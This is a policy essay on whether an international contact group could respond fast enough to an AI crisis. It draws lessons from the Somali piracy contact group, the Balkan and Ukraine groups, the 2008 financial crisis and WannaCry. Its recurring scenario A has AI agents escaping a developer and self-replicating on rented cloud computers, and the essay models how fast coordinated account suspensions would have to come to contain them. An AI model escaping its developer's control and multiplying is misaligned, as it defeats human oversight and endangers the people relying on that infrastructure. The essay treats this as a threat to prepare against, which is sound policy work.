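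**Naval patrols** seem to have deterred pirates, because incidents rose on two occasions when patrols were reduced. NATO ended its operation in December 2016 and the other two naval missions cut their patrols. In 2017 the number of incidents doubled, and pirates hijacked the tanker Aris 13. In 2026 the conflicts around the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz drew warships away again. The International Maritime Bureau, an industry body that tracks piracy, recorded 13 incidents off Somalia in the first seven months, against five in the whole of 2025. By the end of September Somali pirates had hijacked eight vessels, according to Xinhua's *Int'l maritime body urges vigilance amid resurgence of Somalia piracy* (2026). Neither case is conclusive. Incidents fell to three attempted attacks in 2018 although NATO had not returned, and the 2026 crisis also sent more tankers past the Somali coast, giving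 pirates more targets.

Changes on land probably explain why attacks stayed rare better than why they began to fail. Somali communities and local maritime police closed the pirates' bases. But the pirate networks survived and moved into smuggling, and the poverty and illegal fishing that had contributed to piracy remained.

The strongest case for the group comes from its own lessons project. Lessons from Piracy's *FAQ* says that many factors were at work but that success would have been impossible without the group's coordination. Bueger and colleagues thought the group's name might even deter pirates, but they admit in a note that there is no direct evidence of this and that interviewed suspects knew little of the group's work. The shipping industry wrote the practices, the EU ran the reporting centre and the officers in Bahrain coordinated the patrols. The group's clearest contribution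 was in law. It probably also got the other measures started sooner and backed by more governments. Faster action and wider support matter a good deal in an emergency, but they fall far short of ending piracy.

### "Too much talk"

Some participants were blunt about the meetings' flaws. Hopkins, who had chaired the group, remembered "dozens of pro forma scripted statements" in which each government explained why it cared about piracy. Alan Cole, who ran the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's counter-piracy programme, thought the meetings had become more ritualized over time and might lose their experimental spirit.

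The harshest account is in *Focus on Delivery! In conversation with Phil Holihead, IMO* (Lessons from Piracy, 2014). Holihead, who led the IMO's counter-piracy projects, complained to the British chairman at every meeting of the naval working group that there was too much talk and not enough action, and the chairman would answer that it was a political process. He thought too many people attended, some only to make a political point, and that the communiqués were too diluted to be of much use. He praised the legal group, which was smaller, settled on a few tasks, finished them and "walked away from the problem". He also praised SHADE, where the people who had to solve a problem discussed it directly.

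Holihead worked for the IMO, which believed that the group was doing the IMO's work. But he acknowledged that the group was useful. He and NATO's representative had agreed the outline of a NATO training programme over coffee at two of its meetings. He also accepted that the plenary was needed to persuade governments to keep paying for warships, because two captains and half a dozen others around a table in Bahrain would not succeed.

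Informality caused another problem, which only became clear once the attacks had stopped. The industry's advice included a map of a "High Risk Area", a quick fix that nobody had documented properly. People confused this area with the separate zones used by insurers, labour negotiators and navies, and some governments wrote it into their rules. From 2012 states argued over how to shrink it. Pakistan, for example, said that it was hurting the country's trade. There was no procedure for changing the map, so the group had to improvise one.

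### From emergency to routine

With few attacks to discuss, the group spent years debating its own structure and future. In 2014 it cut its working groups from five to three and its plenaries to one a year. In 2016 members considered widening the group's scope, extending it to other regions or winding it down, and each option had supporters. They also could not agree on how to activate a plenary that would meet only when needed. After the 2017 attacks, they were reluctant to make major changes in case pirates took this as a sign of weakness.

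By 2019 the working groups had stopped meeting. In their review that year, Bueger and colleagues warned that the contact group could become a "zombie international organisation", one that carries on without doing much. They recommended closing the two idle working groups but keeping the annual plenary, the focus on piracy and the well-known name. They also wanted someone to keep the contact list up to date so that the network could mobilise quickly in a crisis. They argued against widening the agenda to problems such as smuggling and illegal fishing, because states agreed less on these and they would take attention away from piracy.

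In January 2022 the members nevertheless renamed the group the Contact Group on Illicit Maritime Activities (CGIMA) and widened its mandate to cover activities from drug trafficking to terrorism (CGPCS, 2022). They also decided not to have working groups. Ten states and 17 organisations attended a meeting in September 2024, according to Seychelles News Agency's *Seychelles is new chair of Contact Group on Illicit Maritime Activities*. In October 2025 some fifty participants met in Bahrain and commended the new chair's ambition to "revive" the group (CGIMA, *1st Strategic Consultative Meeting Communiqué*, 2025).

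When the pirates came back, the group "did not respond", Bueger (2026) writes in *Plenary of the Contact Group on Illicit Maritime Activities (CGIMA)*, although he still considers it potentially important. It held a plenary in late July, three months after the April hijackings. In the meantime, the EU force and its warning centre kept operating, and the industry's advice stayed in effect. At the end of November, six armed pirates boarded a container ship in the Gulf of Aden, but the crew regained control, Schuler (2026) reports in *Pirates Abandon Containership in Gulf of Aden, All Crew Safe*.

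### What carries over to AI

The feature of the piracy group most worth copying is that it included industry. Frontier developers and cloud companies know their systems as well as shipowners know their ships, and they could bring governments a draft plan for who should call whom and what to switch off first. The comparison fits best in scenario C, the provider outage, where the banks and hospitals that lose service would want help, as shipowners did. It is weaker in scenario A, because a developer reporting escaped agents would be admitting that it had lost control of them, while a captain reporting pirates was asking to be rescued.

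The group's narrow purpose also helped. Iran and the US could attend the same meetings because the only subject was piracy. An AI group set up for one kind of incident, such as AI agents running out of control on other people's computers, might bring rivals together in the same way. Members of a group for AI risks in general would disagree about what the problem was, as Bueger and colleagues expected the members of a wider piracy group to do.

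The pirates had no state sponsor, so the navies meeting in Bahrain did not have to wonder whether one of them was helping the pirates. In scenario B, the attack on power grids, members might suspect another member of helping the attackers. A rule against politically sensitive remarks would then keep them from discussing the main issue.

Ships are also easy to see. A hijacked tanker has a name, an owner and a position, and it tends to stay put. Pirates held the Honour 25, for example, for more than four months. Copies of an AI agent on rented computers in several countries would look much like any other customer's software, and they could multiply while someone was counting them. The office in Dubai could act on a phone call because a captain whose ship armed men are boarding knows what is happening, whereas the developer making the call in scenario A might not be sure what was happening.

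## Could a contact group act fast enough?

An acute AI crisis worsens within hours or days. The contact groups for the Balkans, Somali piracy and Ukraine all took longer than that to hold a first meeting. The table counts the time from the event that prompted each group to act. Kosovo has its own row because the Balkan group was already four years old when that crisis began. The last two rows cover crises handled without a contact group.

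| Crisis | Starting event | First meeting | First joint position | First effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | Attack on Gorazde, spring 1994 | About a month | About six weeks | About four months: Serbia closes its border with the Bosnian Serbs |
| Kosovo | Police operation, late February 1998 | About 10 days | About 10 days | About a month: UN arms embargo |
| Somali piracy | UN resolution, 16 December 2008 | 29 days | 29 days | 164 days: backing for a fund to pay for trials |
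| Ukraine | Russian invasion, 24 February 2022 | 61 days | 61 days | 61 days: new pledges of weapons |
| Financial crisis | Failure of Lehman Brothers, 15 September 2008 | None needed | 3 days | 3 days: more lending in dollars |
| WannaCry | Outbreak, May 2017 | None | None | Same day: a researcher stops the spread |

Measuring from these starting events makes the groups look faster than they were. By the spring of 1994 the war in Bosnia had been going on for two years, and pirates had been seizing ships off Somalia for months before the UN resolution.

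### What the groups did with the time

It is uncertain when the Balkan group's foreign ministers first met. Schwegmann writes that they met in London on 26 April 1994. But Daly (1994), in *Diplomacy takes off as need for air attacks fades*, reported a day later that the French and Russian ministers were still hoping for a meeting the following week, so the people in London were probably officials. The group published its principles on 13 May. Nearly twelve weeks later, the government in Belgrade cut its ties with the Bosnian Serbs (*Yugoslavia Cuts Ties To Bosnian Serbs*, The Christian Science Monitor).

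The same group acted much faster over Kosovo. Serbian police began a large operation there at the end of February 1998, and on 4 March five of the six members called a ministerial meeting for 9 March, according to Serbian Digest's *The Ultimatum*. The ministers met in London and issued the Contact Group's *Statement on Kosovo* (1998) the same day. They gave Milosevic ten days to withdraw his special police and set a date for their next meeting.

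The ministers also worked around their own consensus rule. Russia would not accept two of the four sanctions, a visa ban on officials and a halt to export credits, so the ministers recorded its refusal in the text and the others went ahead. Three weeks later, *Security Council resolution 1160 (1998)* made the arms embargo binding. The ministers probably saved several weeks because they had already worked together for four years.

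The US State Department's *Inaugural Meeting of the Contact Group on Somali Piracy* (2009) gave two days' notice of the piracy group's first meeting, at which members agreed a statement. The group's first practical effect is harder to date. The table counts the fund for trials as the first, which members endorsed in the communiqué of the Contact Group on Piracy off the Coast of Somalia's *Third Plenary Meeting of CGPCS* (2009). But members did not formally adopt terms for cooperation between China's navy and the Western coalition until more than a year after the first meeting, as the chairman announced at the United Nations' *Press Conference on Work of Contact Group on Piracy off Somali Coast* (2010).

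Ukraine's supporters showed how quickly governments can meet once someone decides to convene them. In less than a week, the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, assembled more than forty governments at Ramstein, an American air base in Germany, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Austin*. Several pledged new weapons that day, including 50 anti-aircraft vehicles from Germany.

But the Ramstein meeting came two months after the invasion, when the urgent work had already started. The UK government dates the first donor conference to 25 February 2022, the day after the invasion began. In March the US military command in Europe set up a centre to coordinate deliveries, according to Defense News' *US, allies to meet monthly on Ukraine defense needs*. The contact group widened and sustained that effort. After just over a month, Austin credited the group with donations and deliveries, according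 to Garamone's *U.S. Defense Leaders Pleased by Progress of Ukraine Contact Group*, though Austin had created the group himself.

The WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and a researcher stopped it that evening. Even a contact group that assembled as fast as the one at Ramstein would have met several days after the spread had ended.

Britain struggled to keep up with the attack even within its own borders. Wilkinson and colleagues report that more than a third of National Health Service trusts, which run hospitals and other services, found files encrypted, and some trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them in time. The attack cost the health service £92 million.

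### Why the central banks were quicker

The 2008 financial crisis also crossed borders within days, and officials kept up with it much better. Three days after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the US Federal Reserve and five other central banks announced a joint expansion of lending in dollars. On 8 October, six central banks cut interest rates together.

They could do this partly because the Federal Reserve had already opened credit lines to the European and Swiss central banks in December 2007. In September 2008 it only had to enlarge those lines and open similar ones to three more central banks. The people involved had also dealt with each other for years, and they had a year of practice responding to the market trouble that began in the summer of 2007.

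They also agreed on what was happening. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that economists already understood how trouble at one bank spreads to others, and that officials in different countries described it in the same terms. Officials therefore didn't have to spend the first week arguing about whether it was a banking crisis.

Above all, the people on the phone had the power to act, because a central bank can lend money or change its interest rate by its own decision. Even the financial response slowed down where officials lacked that power. The American bank bailout needed the approval of Congress, and it became law only on 3 October, after the House of Representatives had voted it down on 29 September.

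Like the officials who had to wait for Congress, foreign ministers usually need approval from others before they can act. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Allies Backtrack on Use of Force Against Serbs* reported that the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, insisted in July 1994 that the Balkan Contact Group could do no more than apply economic pressure. He doubted that even the US had the power to impose a solution.

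Wilkinson and colleagues compared the 2008 response with WannaCry and the COVID-19 pandemic, and concluded that it succeeded because it met four conditions at once:

- The crisis hurt all the major economies in much the same way.
- Capable institutions already existed.
- People agreed on the cause.
- A few officials had the authority to act quickly.

Britain's handling of WannaCry met several of these conditions, because the new National Cyber Security Centre had the expertise and others deferred to it. Internationally, the attack changed little, since no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. COVID-19 was large enough that it should have produced cooperation, but governments disputed the virus's origin and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization could not compel them to act.

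The paper is a limited guide to the first hours of an emergency because it has only three cases and is mainly about the governance that follows a crisis. For example, it counts the new banking rules that came after 2008 as part of the success. Equal harm probably matters more for such later reforms than on the first day, when governments may not know who will be hurt, but the other three conditions matter from the start.

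Scenario C, the sudden failure of a widely used AI provider, comes closest to meeting all four. Many countries would lose the same service at once, and the outage would be obvious. Scenario A, the escaped agents, is less promising. The AI security institutes have expertise but mostly advise and test, the cause might be unclear for days, and the authority would belong to the countries that host the developer and the computers. In Scenario B, the attack on power grids and water systems, governments could end up arguing over who started it, as they did with COVID-19.

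### Deciding in advance what counts as an emergency

Central bankers could watch the markets freeze. In an AI crisis, someone first has to decide that there is a crisis, and a group that acts by consensus could lose a day on that question alone. Agreed triggers are meant to settle it beforehand. The most detailed proposal is the framework by Gomez and colleagues, in which an official takes an incident through eight questions in order:

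1. Did an AI system help to cause the incident, and how certain is that?
2. Do the rules exclude this kind of incident, as some do for military uses?
3. Is it one of the three kinds of event, such as loss of control, that trigger a response before anyone has confirmed harm? If so, the official escalates it at once.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the official assesses them together.
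5. What kind of harm has occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it take international coordination?
7. Would permanent damage in one country have consequences in others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it expose a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The answers determine whether to escalate the incident for an international response, alert other governments, or discard it. The third question matters most for speed. Gomez and colleagues modelled it on the World Health Organization's rules, under which a government must report even a single case of smallpox. They argue that acting this early is justified when there is little time, the likely harm is severe and irreversible, and no single organisation can see the whole chain of events. For example, a developer whose model weights are stolen may never see what the thief does with them.

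Triggers depend on definitions, and Gomez and Machado list loss of control among the areas where definitions are weakest. Suppose a developer finds one copy of its agent on an unknown server and deletes it ten minutes later. Two duty officers reading the same rule could reasonably disagree about whether that was a loss of control, and scenario A might begin this way.

The other gap is a lack of data. Developers see most of the early signs but have the least reason to report them. A pattern across several companies would be visible only if they shared records in a common format, which they do not yet do.

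The order of the framework's questions could also cause trouble in scenario B. The first question is about AI, but the operators of a power grid would see an attack and might not know for days that the attacker was using AI. When the team tried the framework on an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, they discarded the case because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Officials can record how sure they are about the cause, but a crisis group would still do better to treat "possibly" as a yes until it learned otherwise.

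Existing laws are not much help as models for triggers. California's SB 53 sets some of its thresholds at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, by which time the emergency would be well under way. The EU's AI Act includes among its triggers breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which nobody could assess in an hour. The EU's rules for technology failures at financial firms are more practical, with thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients or disruption in two or more member states, which would suit scenario C. But they also include a threshold of 24 hours of disruption, which is a long time for a hospital to be without its systems.

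A trigger saves time only if someone has the authority to act when it is met. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that each government pass emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions set beforehand. These powers would let officials quickly demand data from companies, restrict a system's operation for a limited time and open international channels. Courts and public reporting would serve as a check. The paper also suggests drafting international agreements early and keeping them ready. The US had a full draft of an amendment to cut hydrofluorocarbons, a family of powerful greenhouse gases, years before governments were willing to adopt one in 2016.

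Prior authorisation suits a contact group well, because members can do their slow bargaining before the crisis and need no consensus during it. But governments would have to let a duty officer interrupt a large company's business on incomplete evidence, and some of the alarms would be false. They are more likely to accept this for reversible steps, such as suspending a cloud account for two days. Ministers could keep decisions about irreversible steps for themselves.

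### Scenario A, hour by hour

The timeline below compares a contact group that forms when the crisis begins with one that already has duty officers, agreed triggers and pre-authorised actions. The numbers are invented for illustration. At hour 0, a frontier developer's security staff find 50 copies of its agents on rented computers in three countries. If no one intervenes, the number of copies doubles every 12 hours, reaching 50 × 2^(*t*/12) after *t* hours.

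| Hour | Copies if nobody acts | Group formed on the day | Prepared group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | Security staff call their managers, who call the lawyers. | Security staff call the duty officer at their country's AI security institute, because escaped copies are on the agreed list. |
| 6 | About 70 | The company tells its own government, where several agencies discuss who should lead. | Duty officers in every member state have the same list of accounts. Cloud companies suspend them all at the same time for 48 hours and save the data. |
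| 24 | 200 | The government phones its closest allies. One of the three countries with copies is not among them. | Ministers hold a video call about steps that nobody authorised in advance, such as switching the model off for all its customers. |
| 72 | 3,200 | Ministers hold their first call and agree to ask the cloud companies for help. | Investigators search for copies they missed, and members approach countries outside the group. |

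The left-hand group meets within three days, which is fast by historical standards. The Balkan group needed about ten for Kosovo. The prepared group gains most of its time at hour 6, when officials and companies act on decisions that ministers made months earlier, and much less from getting the ministers together sooner.

Suspending the accounts simultaneously is the step that most needs several governments. If one cloud company acted at hour 6 and another at hour 24, the agents on the second company's computers would have 18 hours to move elsewhere.

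The result depends heavily on how fast the copies multiply. If they doubled every hour, there would be 3,200 of them by hour 6, as many as the slower version reaches on the third day, and even the prepared group would be too late. Only cloud companies that cut off suspicious accounts automatically would act fast enough. If the copies did not multiply at all, a group formed on the day would probably manage. Preparation matters most between these extremes, when the problem grows over a day or two.

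This preparation also changes what a contact group is. Contact groups normally fade, but duty officers, lists of accounts and standing permissions need people to maintain them for years in which nothing may happen. Continuing to exist is not enough, as the piracy group showed in 2026 when it took three months to meet after the April hijackings. Regular exercises, which Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend, would at least show whether members still respond.

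### Which tasks can wait for diplomats?

Of the five tasks in an AI crisis, detection is the most urgent and involves diplomats least. Developers, cloud companies and intelligence services will have detected or missed an incident long before a group of states could meet. Action is nearly as urgent, at least for the first steps. In scenario C, the provider's engineers would start restoring the service without waiting for anyone, but a government might have to decide within hours whether hospitals should get it back before banks.

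Only part of attribution is urgent. Defenders need to know the technical cause at once, because the fix depends on it, but a formal accusation can often wait. The late accusation over WannaCry did defenders no harm, because the malware had long since stopped spreading. Scenario B would allow less time, because the victims would want to put pressure on whichever state was sheltering the attacker while the attack continued, and to do that they would need to agree within days on who was responsible.

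Informing the public starts within hours, so the company and the nearest government would have to speak before any contact group had met. Governments could follow with a common message a day or two later. This would still be useful, since the early accounts may well be wrong and governments would need to correct them together.

A contact group could make many of the decisions in an AI crisis fast enough. The order to suspend an account cannot wait for a meeting, but ministers could take several days to decide when to let a developer restart its model, what to offer a state outside the group for its help, and when to call the emergency over. They could answer these questions better on the third day than in the first hour, when nobody would know much.

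## Which states, and which companies, would have to take part?

A contact group can get escaped agents suspended within hours only if its members have some power over the computers the agents are using. The obvious starting point for choosing members is Moisés Naím's rule, from *Minilateralism*, of inviting only the few countries that can make the largest difference. Naím estimated this "magic number" of countries for several problems. For climate change it was about 20, because the 20 biggest polluters produced 75 per cent of greenhouse gases. For nuclear proliferation it was 21, and for HIV/AIDS it was 19, because 19 countries had nearly two thirds of the deaths.

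The climate list contains the countries that cause the damage, while the HIV list contains the countries harmed by the disease. Naím could use whichever list was convenient because he was mainly arguing against negotiating with 200 countries at once. The choice matters much more in an AI crisis, because many of the countries harmed could do little to stop it.

### Who controls the models and the computers

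Most frontier developers are American or Chinese. According to BestHub's *2026 AI Index*, a summary of Stanford University's yearly AI survey, American developers released 50 of the leading models of 2025, Chinese developers 30 and South Korean developers 5. The United States and China account for an even larger share of the computing power used for training, nearly all of it according to a chart by Poleg with data up to August 2026.

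The US has far more computing power than China. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10 per cent to China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report based on Epoch AI's data, gives the US 78 per cent of the computing power added in the first half of 2026. China has three of the world's 60 or so largest AI data centres, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026).

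Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Google alone has about a quarter, while all Chinese companies together have just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the computing power they use, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and a smaller firm, CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon.

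It is often unclear which government has power over a given machine. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a computer's location doesn't settle who uses it, because customers can rent it from anywhere. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) compare where AI suppliers have their headquarters with where the work takes place, and warn that neither gives a government control. Swiss companies supply nine of the 137 inputs they track, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one input, while four activities take place in Vietnam. Suppose an escaped agent is running on a computer in Malaysia that an American company owns and a Brazilian customer rents. Malaysia could send police to the building, the US could pressure the company, and Brazil could question the customer.

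Chip manufacture is the most concentrated part of the industry, but controlling it would help least in an emergency. Taiwan made about 90 per cent of leading-edge AI chips in 2025, South Korea 6 per cent, the US 3 per cent and China 1 per cent, according to *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing from WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese firms. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. But escaped agents run on chips already installed, which would keep working even if Taiwan stopped exports on the first day of a crisis.

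National shares are also a less useful guide for governments in an AI crisis than in climate policy. If the countries behind 75 per cent of emissions halve theirs, global emissions fall by more than a third, but escaped agents can replace the copies that governments shut down. Suppose the copies in scenario A double every 12 hours, as in the earlier timeline, and are spread around the world in proportion to computing power. If the US shut down every copy on its territory, the remaining 28 per cent would return to the original number in about 22 hours. If China did the same at the same moment, the recovery would take about 30 hours. If 99 per cent of all copies were shut down, it would take more than three days.

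In practice, copies would spread less evenly, and governments could keep shutting down new ones. But the last few countries still matter far out of proportion to their share of the computers, so the magic number for an incident like scenario A is probably larger than Naím's rule would give.

### Who could stop the harm, and who would suffer it?

| Scenario | Who could stop the harm | Who would suffer it |
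|---|---|---|
| A: escaped agents | The developer, the cloud companies, and the governments with power over either or over the buildings where the computers are | Nobody knows at first; possibly countries with no developer and no large data centre |
| B: AI-driven attack on power and water | The operators, the software firms that can fix the weakness, the developer if the attacker is using its service, and the state where the attacker works | The states that the attacker picks |
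| C: failure of an AI provider | The provider's engineers and its cloud company | Banks, hospitals and their customers in every country that relies on the provider |

The gap is widest in scenario C. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, while the US and China control most of the infrastructure behind it, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). If an American provider failed, Naím's magic number would be one country, or perhaps zero, since the provider's engineers might restore service without any government's help. A contact group would still help decide who gets service back first. The American government would be under pressure to prioritize American hospitals, and other countries would want a forum where they could object.

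In scenario B the two lists overlap, because the states under attack can do a lot to defend themselves. But the state the attacker operates from could do the most, and it may be the least willing to help.

### Models that nobody can recall

Scenarios A and B in the table apply only if a company still controls the model. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, matched the best American models in early 2025, according to BestHub's summary. Open-weight models can also be fairly small. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, a large American model, but gets comparable results on several benchmarks, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

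Once thousands of people have copies of a model, neither the developer nor its government can take it back. The developer can remove the download page, but anyone with a copy can upload the model elsewhere. Governments have trouble controlling even chips, which are much harder to move than files. Epoch AI's median estimate is that about a third of China's computing power comes from chips smuggled in despite American export controls.

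If the attacker in scenario B ran an open-weight model on his own computers, the developer would have no account to close, which would remove one of the best ways to stop the attack. The developer might never even learn of it. Power grid operators, software firms and the police in the country he was working from would then have to respond. If the agents in scenario A used an open-weight model, the cloud companies could shut them all down, but somebody could start them again the next day.

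But cloud companies would keep some influence, because running thousands of copies takes a lot of chips. In scenario C, open weights would help. A hospital with its own copy of an open-weight model could keep working while its usual AI provider was down.

Open-weight models weaken the case for a very small group. A developer's home government has less power to shut them down, so the response depends more on countries that have no frontier developer.

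### A group of allies

The Ukraine Defense Contact Group shows how large a group of like-minded states can get and still function. *Why the resurgence of power politics favours informal governance*, by Biedermann and Stephen, puts its membership at 57 states plus the EU and traces its creation to the Russian veto that had paralysed the Security Council. The group's size causes less trouble than one might expect because members rarely have to make joint decisions. Each decides for itself what weapons to give, so Germany can send tanks without Portugal's consent.

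The US has already gathered a similar set of states around AI. In December 2025, seven countries launched Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (ITIF, 2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026, and 35 for a separate statement on AI. In November, ten of the participating countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes as an effort to stop unauthorised transfer or misuse of the technology. The ten are the US, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the UK.

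An allied group of this kind would probably do well in scenario C, since the largest providers are American. In scenario A it would cover between 72 and 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power, depending on how many countries outside China joined. In scenario B the members could share what they knew about the attack, help one another repair the damage, and jointly name the attacker if they agreed on who was responsible.

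A contact group without China could do very little about computers there or agents that had escaped from a Chinese developer. The Ukraine group could leave Russia out because its purpose was to help Ukraine fight Russia. An AI group might need China's help on the first day, and Pax Silica is a poor place to ask for it. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, describes the initiative's aim as setting "a political and material perimeter". *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) calls for democracies to build AI infrastructure together so that they pull ahead. A Chinese official with an accident to report would hesitate to contact a group formed to outcompete China.

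Pax Silica also has the wrong members for a crisis because its founders chose them with supply chains in mind. The ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration include no EU country, although the EU's laws apply to every AI provider that sells there. The EU did join the wider initiative in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

### The United States, China and a few others

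If a group included both leading powers, its members would have authority over nearly every frontier developer. It could respond to an escape whichever country it started in, and if the attacker in scenario B were working from China, a member could have him arrested. The other members might be the EU, Japan, the UK and perhaps India, for a total of six, the same as the Balkan group at its largest.

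In the calculation above, adding China's computers to America's gains only about eight hours. China's participation would matter much more if the developer were Chinese, because the people who understood the system, and the officials who could give them orders, would be in China. It would also matter more if the agents were moving to places where nobody was looking for them.

Wilkinson and colleagues think the US-China rivalry makes binding agreements close to impossible for now. The US sees no reason to accept limits on its industry through a treaty, and China cannot accept inspections that let outsiders see a model's weights or how a company trained it. The mood has not improved since their paper came out in March. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that the US took part only at working level in one of the year's international meetings.

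Their objections mostly concern inspection and permanent limits, but a crisis group could ask for far less. To suspend 50 accounts, a Chinese official needs a list of them and some confidence that it is genuine, without having to let anyone into a Chinese laboratory. The US and China could cooperate on this while disagreeing about almost everything else, as Iran and the US did against pirates.

Such a group would do worst in scenario B. If the other members suspected China of sheltering the attacker, or China suspected the US, the group could not discuss its response with the suspect present, and the suspect could block any action against it because decisions require consensus. The US and China might also decide they don't need the other four members. Whatever comes of their own talks on AI, they could settle a crisis by phone and tell everyone else afterwards.

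### How many others?

The middle powers, countries such as the UK, Japan and Brazil that have influence but don't lead in AI, have a reasonable claim to take part. They would bear much of the harm from a crisis, and their police and courts have power over the computers on their territory. Wilkinson and colleagues add that governments left out of the response will have the new rules imposed on them.

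A few of them also have something to bargain with. The Dutch and the Taiwanese could not stop escaped agents by withholding machines or chips, but when there is no crisis they could demand a seat in return for cooperating on supply. Elcano's analysis casts doubt on whether Europe would manage this, because Europe has no cohesive industrial policy for semiconductors. China would also refuse to join a group that treated Taiwan as a state, so a group that included China would have to reach Taiwan's companies some other way.

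The main argument against more members is speed. Suppose each government had a 95 per cent chance of being ready to agree to something within six hours. All six members of a small group would be ready about 74 per cent of the time. The figure falls to 28 per cent with 25 members, as many as Pax Silica had in August, and to 5 per cent with 58, the size of the Ukraine group. The 95 per cent is invented, and real governments don't decide independently, since many would follow Washington. But a group that acts by consensus does get slower with each member.

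Larger groups also tend to take on other business. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting that Brookings describes. Governments were the only kind of participant to rank capacity-building (help for countries to develop their own AI) first, while most other kinds put safety first. Governments can reasonably want this help, but discussing it would use up the time of a group meant for emergencies. Whitfield also warns that running a group can itself become time-consuming.

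The strongest states might not join a large group. Biedermann and Stephen argue that powerful states like informal groups because they see binding commitments as concessions to weaker states. A group in which 30 governments could each block a decision would lose most of that appeal.

### A small core and a wider ring

The Ukraine group suggests that a large membership does little harm when each country can act separately, but a lot when all must agree. Each country can suspend accounts by itself, just as it can give weapons, but naming a culprit or declaring the emergency over takes a joint decision. Whitfield recommends tiers for a similar reason, to include more states without losing effectiveness.

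An AI contact group could have a core of about six governments that make joint decisions, and a wider group open to any country with cloud data centers on its territory. Each country in the wider group would name a duty officer and make sure in advance that the officer could get a cloud account suspended for two days. Naím wanted small groups to admit any country willing to follow the rules. Here, new members would have to join before a crisis, because a country that joined during one would be too late to help in its first days.

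Pax Silica's rough tiers, of ten, 25 and 35 signatories, reflect how closely each country is willing to work with Washington. A crisis group would instead want to know which countries have the computers, and that might put Malaysia ahead of a closer American ally.

This arrangement suits scenario A best. The core could send out a list of accounts, and fifty countries could act on it without meeting. If either side found it easier, China could stay outside the core and still receive the list, then act on it or quietly decline. For scenario C, the core would need a temporary seat or two for the countries worst affected. Otherwise, the governments deciding who gets the service back would all have enough influence to protect their own interests.

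The ring would help little with scenario B. Countries might agree to suspend an account for two days on the word of six governments, but they are unlikely to accuse another state on the same basis. Some countries would also resent carrying out decisions they had no part in, and a duty officer with doubts could take a day to answer.

### Members, observers or parties to instruct?

If Naím's rule counted companies, Google would get a seat before almost any government. Giving companies a seat has some precedent. The US government and the World Economic Forum launched the First Movers Coalition in 2021 to create demand for low-carbon goods. It has more than 100 members, according to the World Economic Forum's *What is 'minilateralism' and why is it on the rise?* (2026). Spain was the 14th country to join. But its members promise only to buy certain things themselves, and don't vote on one another's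 businesses.

A company with a full seat in a crisis group would be voting on whether to shut down its own product or a rival's. Google, for example, rents computers to Anthropic and also competes with it. If Anthropic's agents escaped on Google's machines, Google would have to close the accounts. It might then gain customers if ministers kept Anthropic's model switched off for a month, so other governments would want someone else to decide whether the model stayed off, however honest Google was.

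Governments could instead keep the companies out of the group and send them orders. That would make it clear who is responsible, but ministers would be giving orders without engineers present. They might, for example, tell a cloud company to close the accounts involved one by one as investigators found them, when it needed to close them all at once.

Observer status is the usual compromise for companies. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports that company representatives joined some of the sessions at Pax Silica's second summit. This works for a summit, but a representative who attends occasional sessions is little help when a duty officer needs an account closed in the middle of the night.

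The best role for companies would probably depend on the level of the meeting. At the working level, they should be full participants. They should help write the procedures, as shipowners did in the effort against piracy, and have their own people on the call list. When ministers meet to decide something that affects a company's business, its representatives should explain the options and then leave.

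The list could not include every company. The obvious candidates are the frontier developers, the four American giants that rent out their computers (Meta mostly uses its own), CoreWeave and the main Chinese cloud firms. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest building crisis coordination into existing industry bodies, which would let one contact desk reach many firms at once. That desk would also need to reach small cloud companies. They own little of the world's computing power, but they may have nobody watching for suspicious customers at night, and an escaped AI agent might last longest on their machines.

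## Would members tell each other what they know?

A call list is useful only if the people on it pass on what they know. Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer notices that one of the company's agents is running on a stranger's server. For a foreign government to hear about it, the engineer has to tell a manager, the company has to tell its own government, and that government has to tell the foreign one. Each may have a reason to keep quiet or to wait until they know more.

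### What stops a warning

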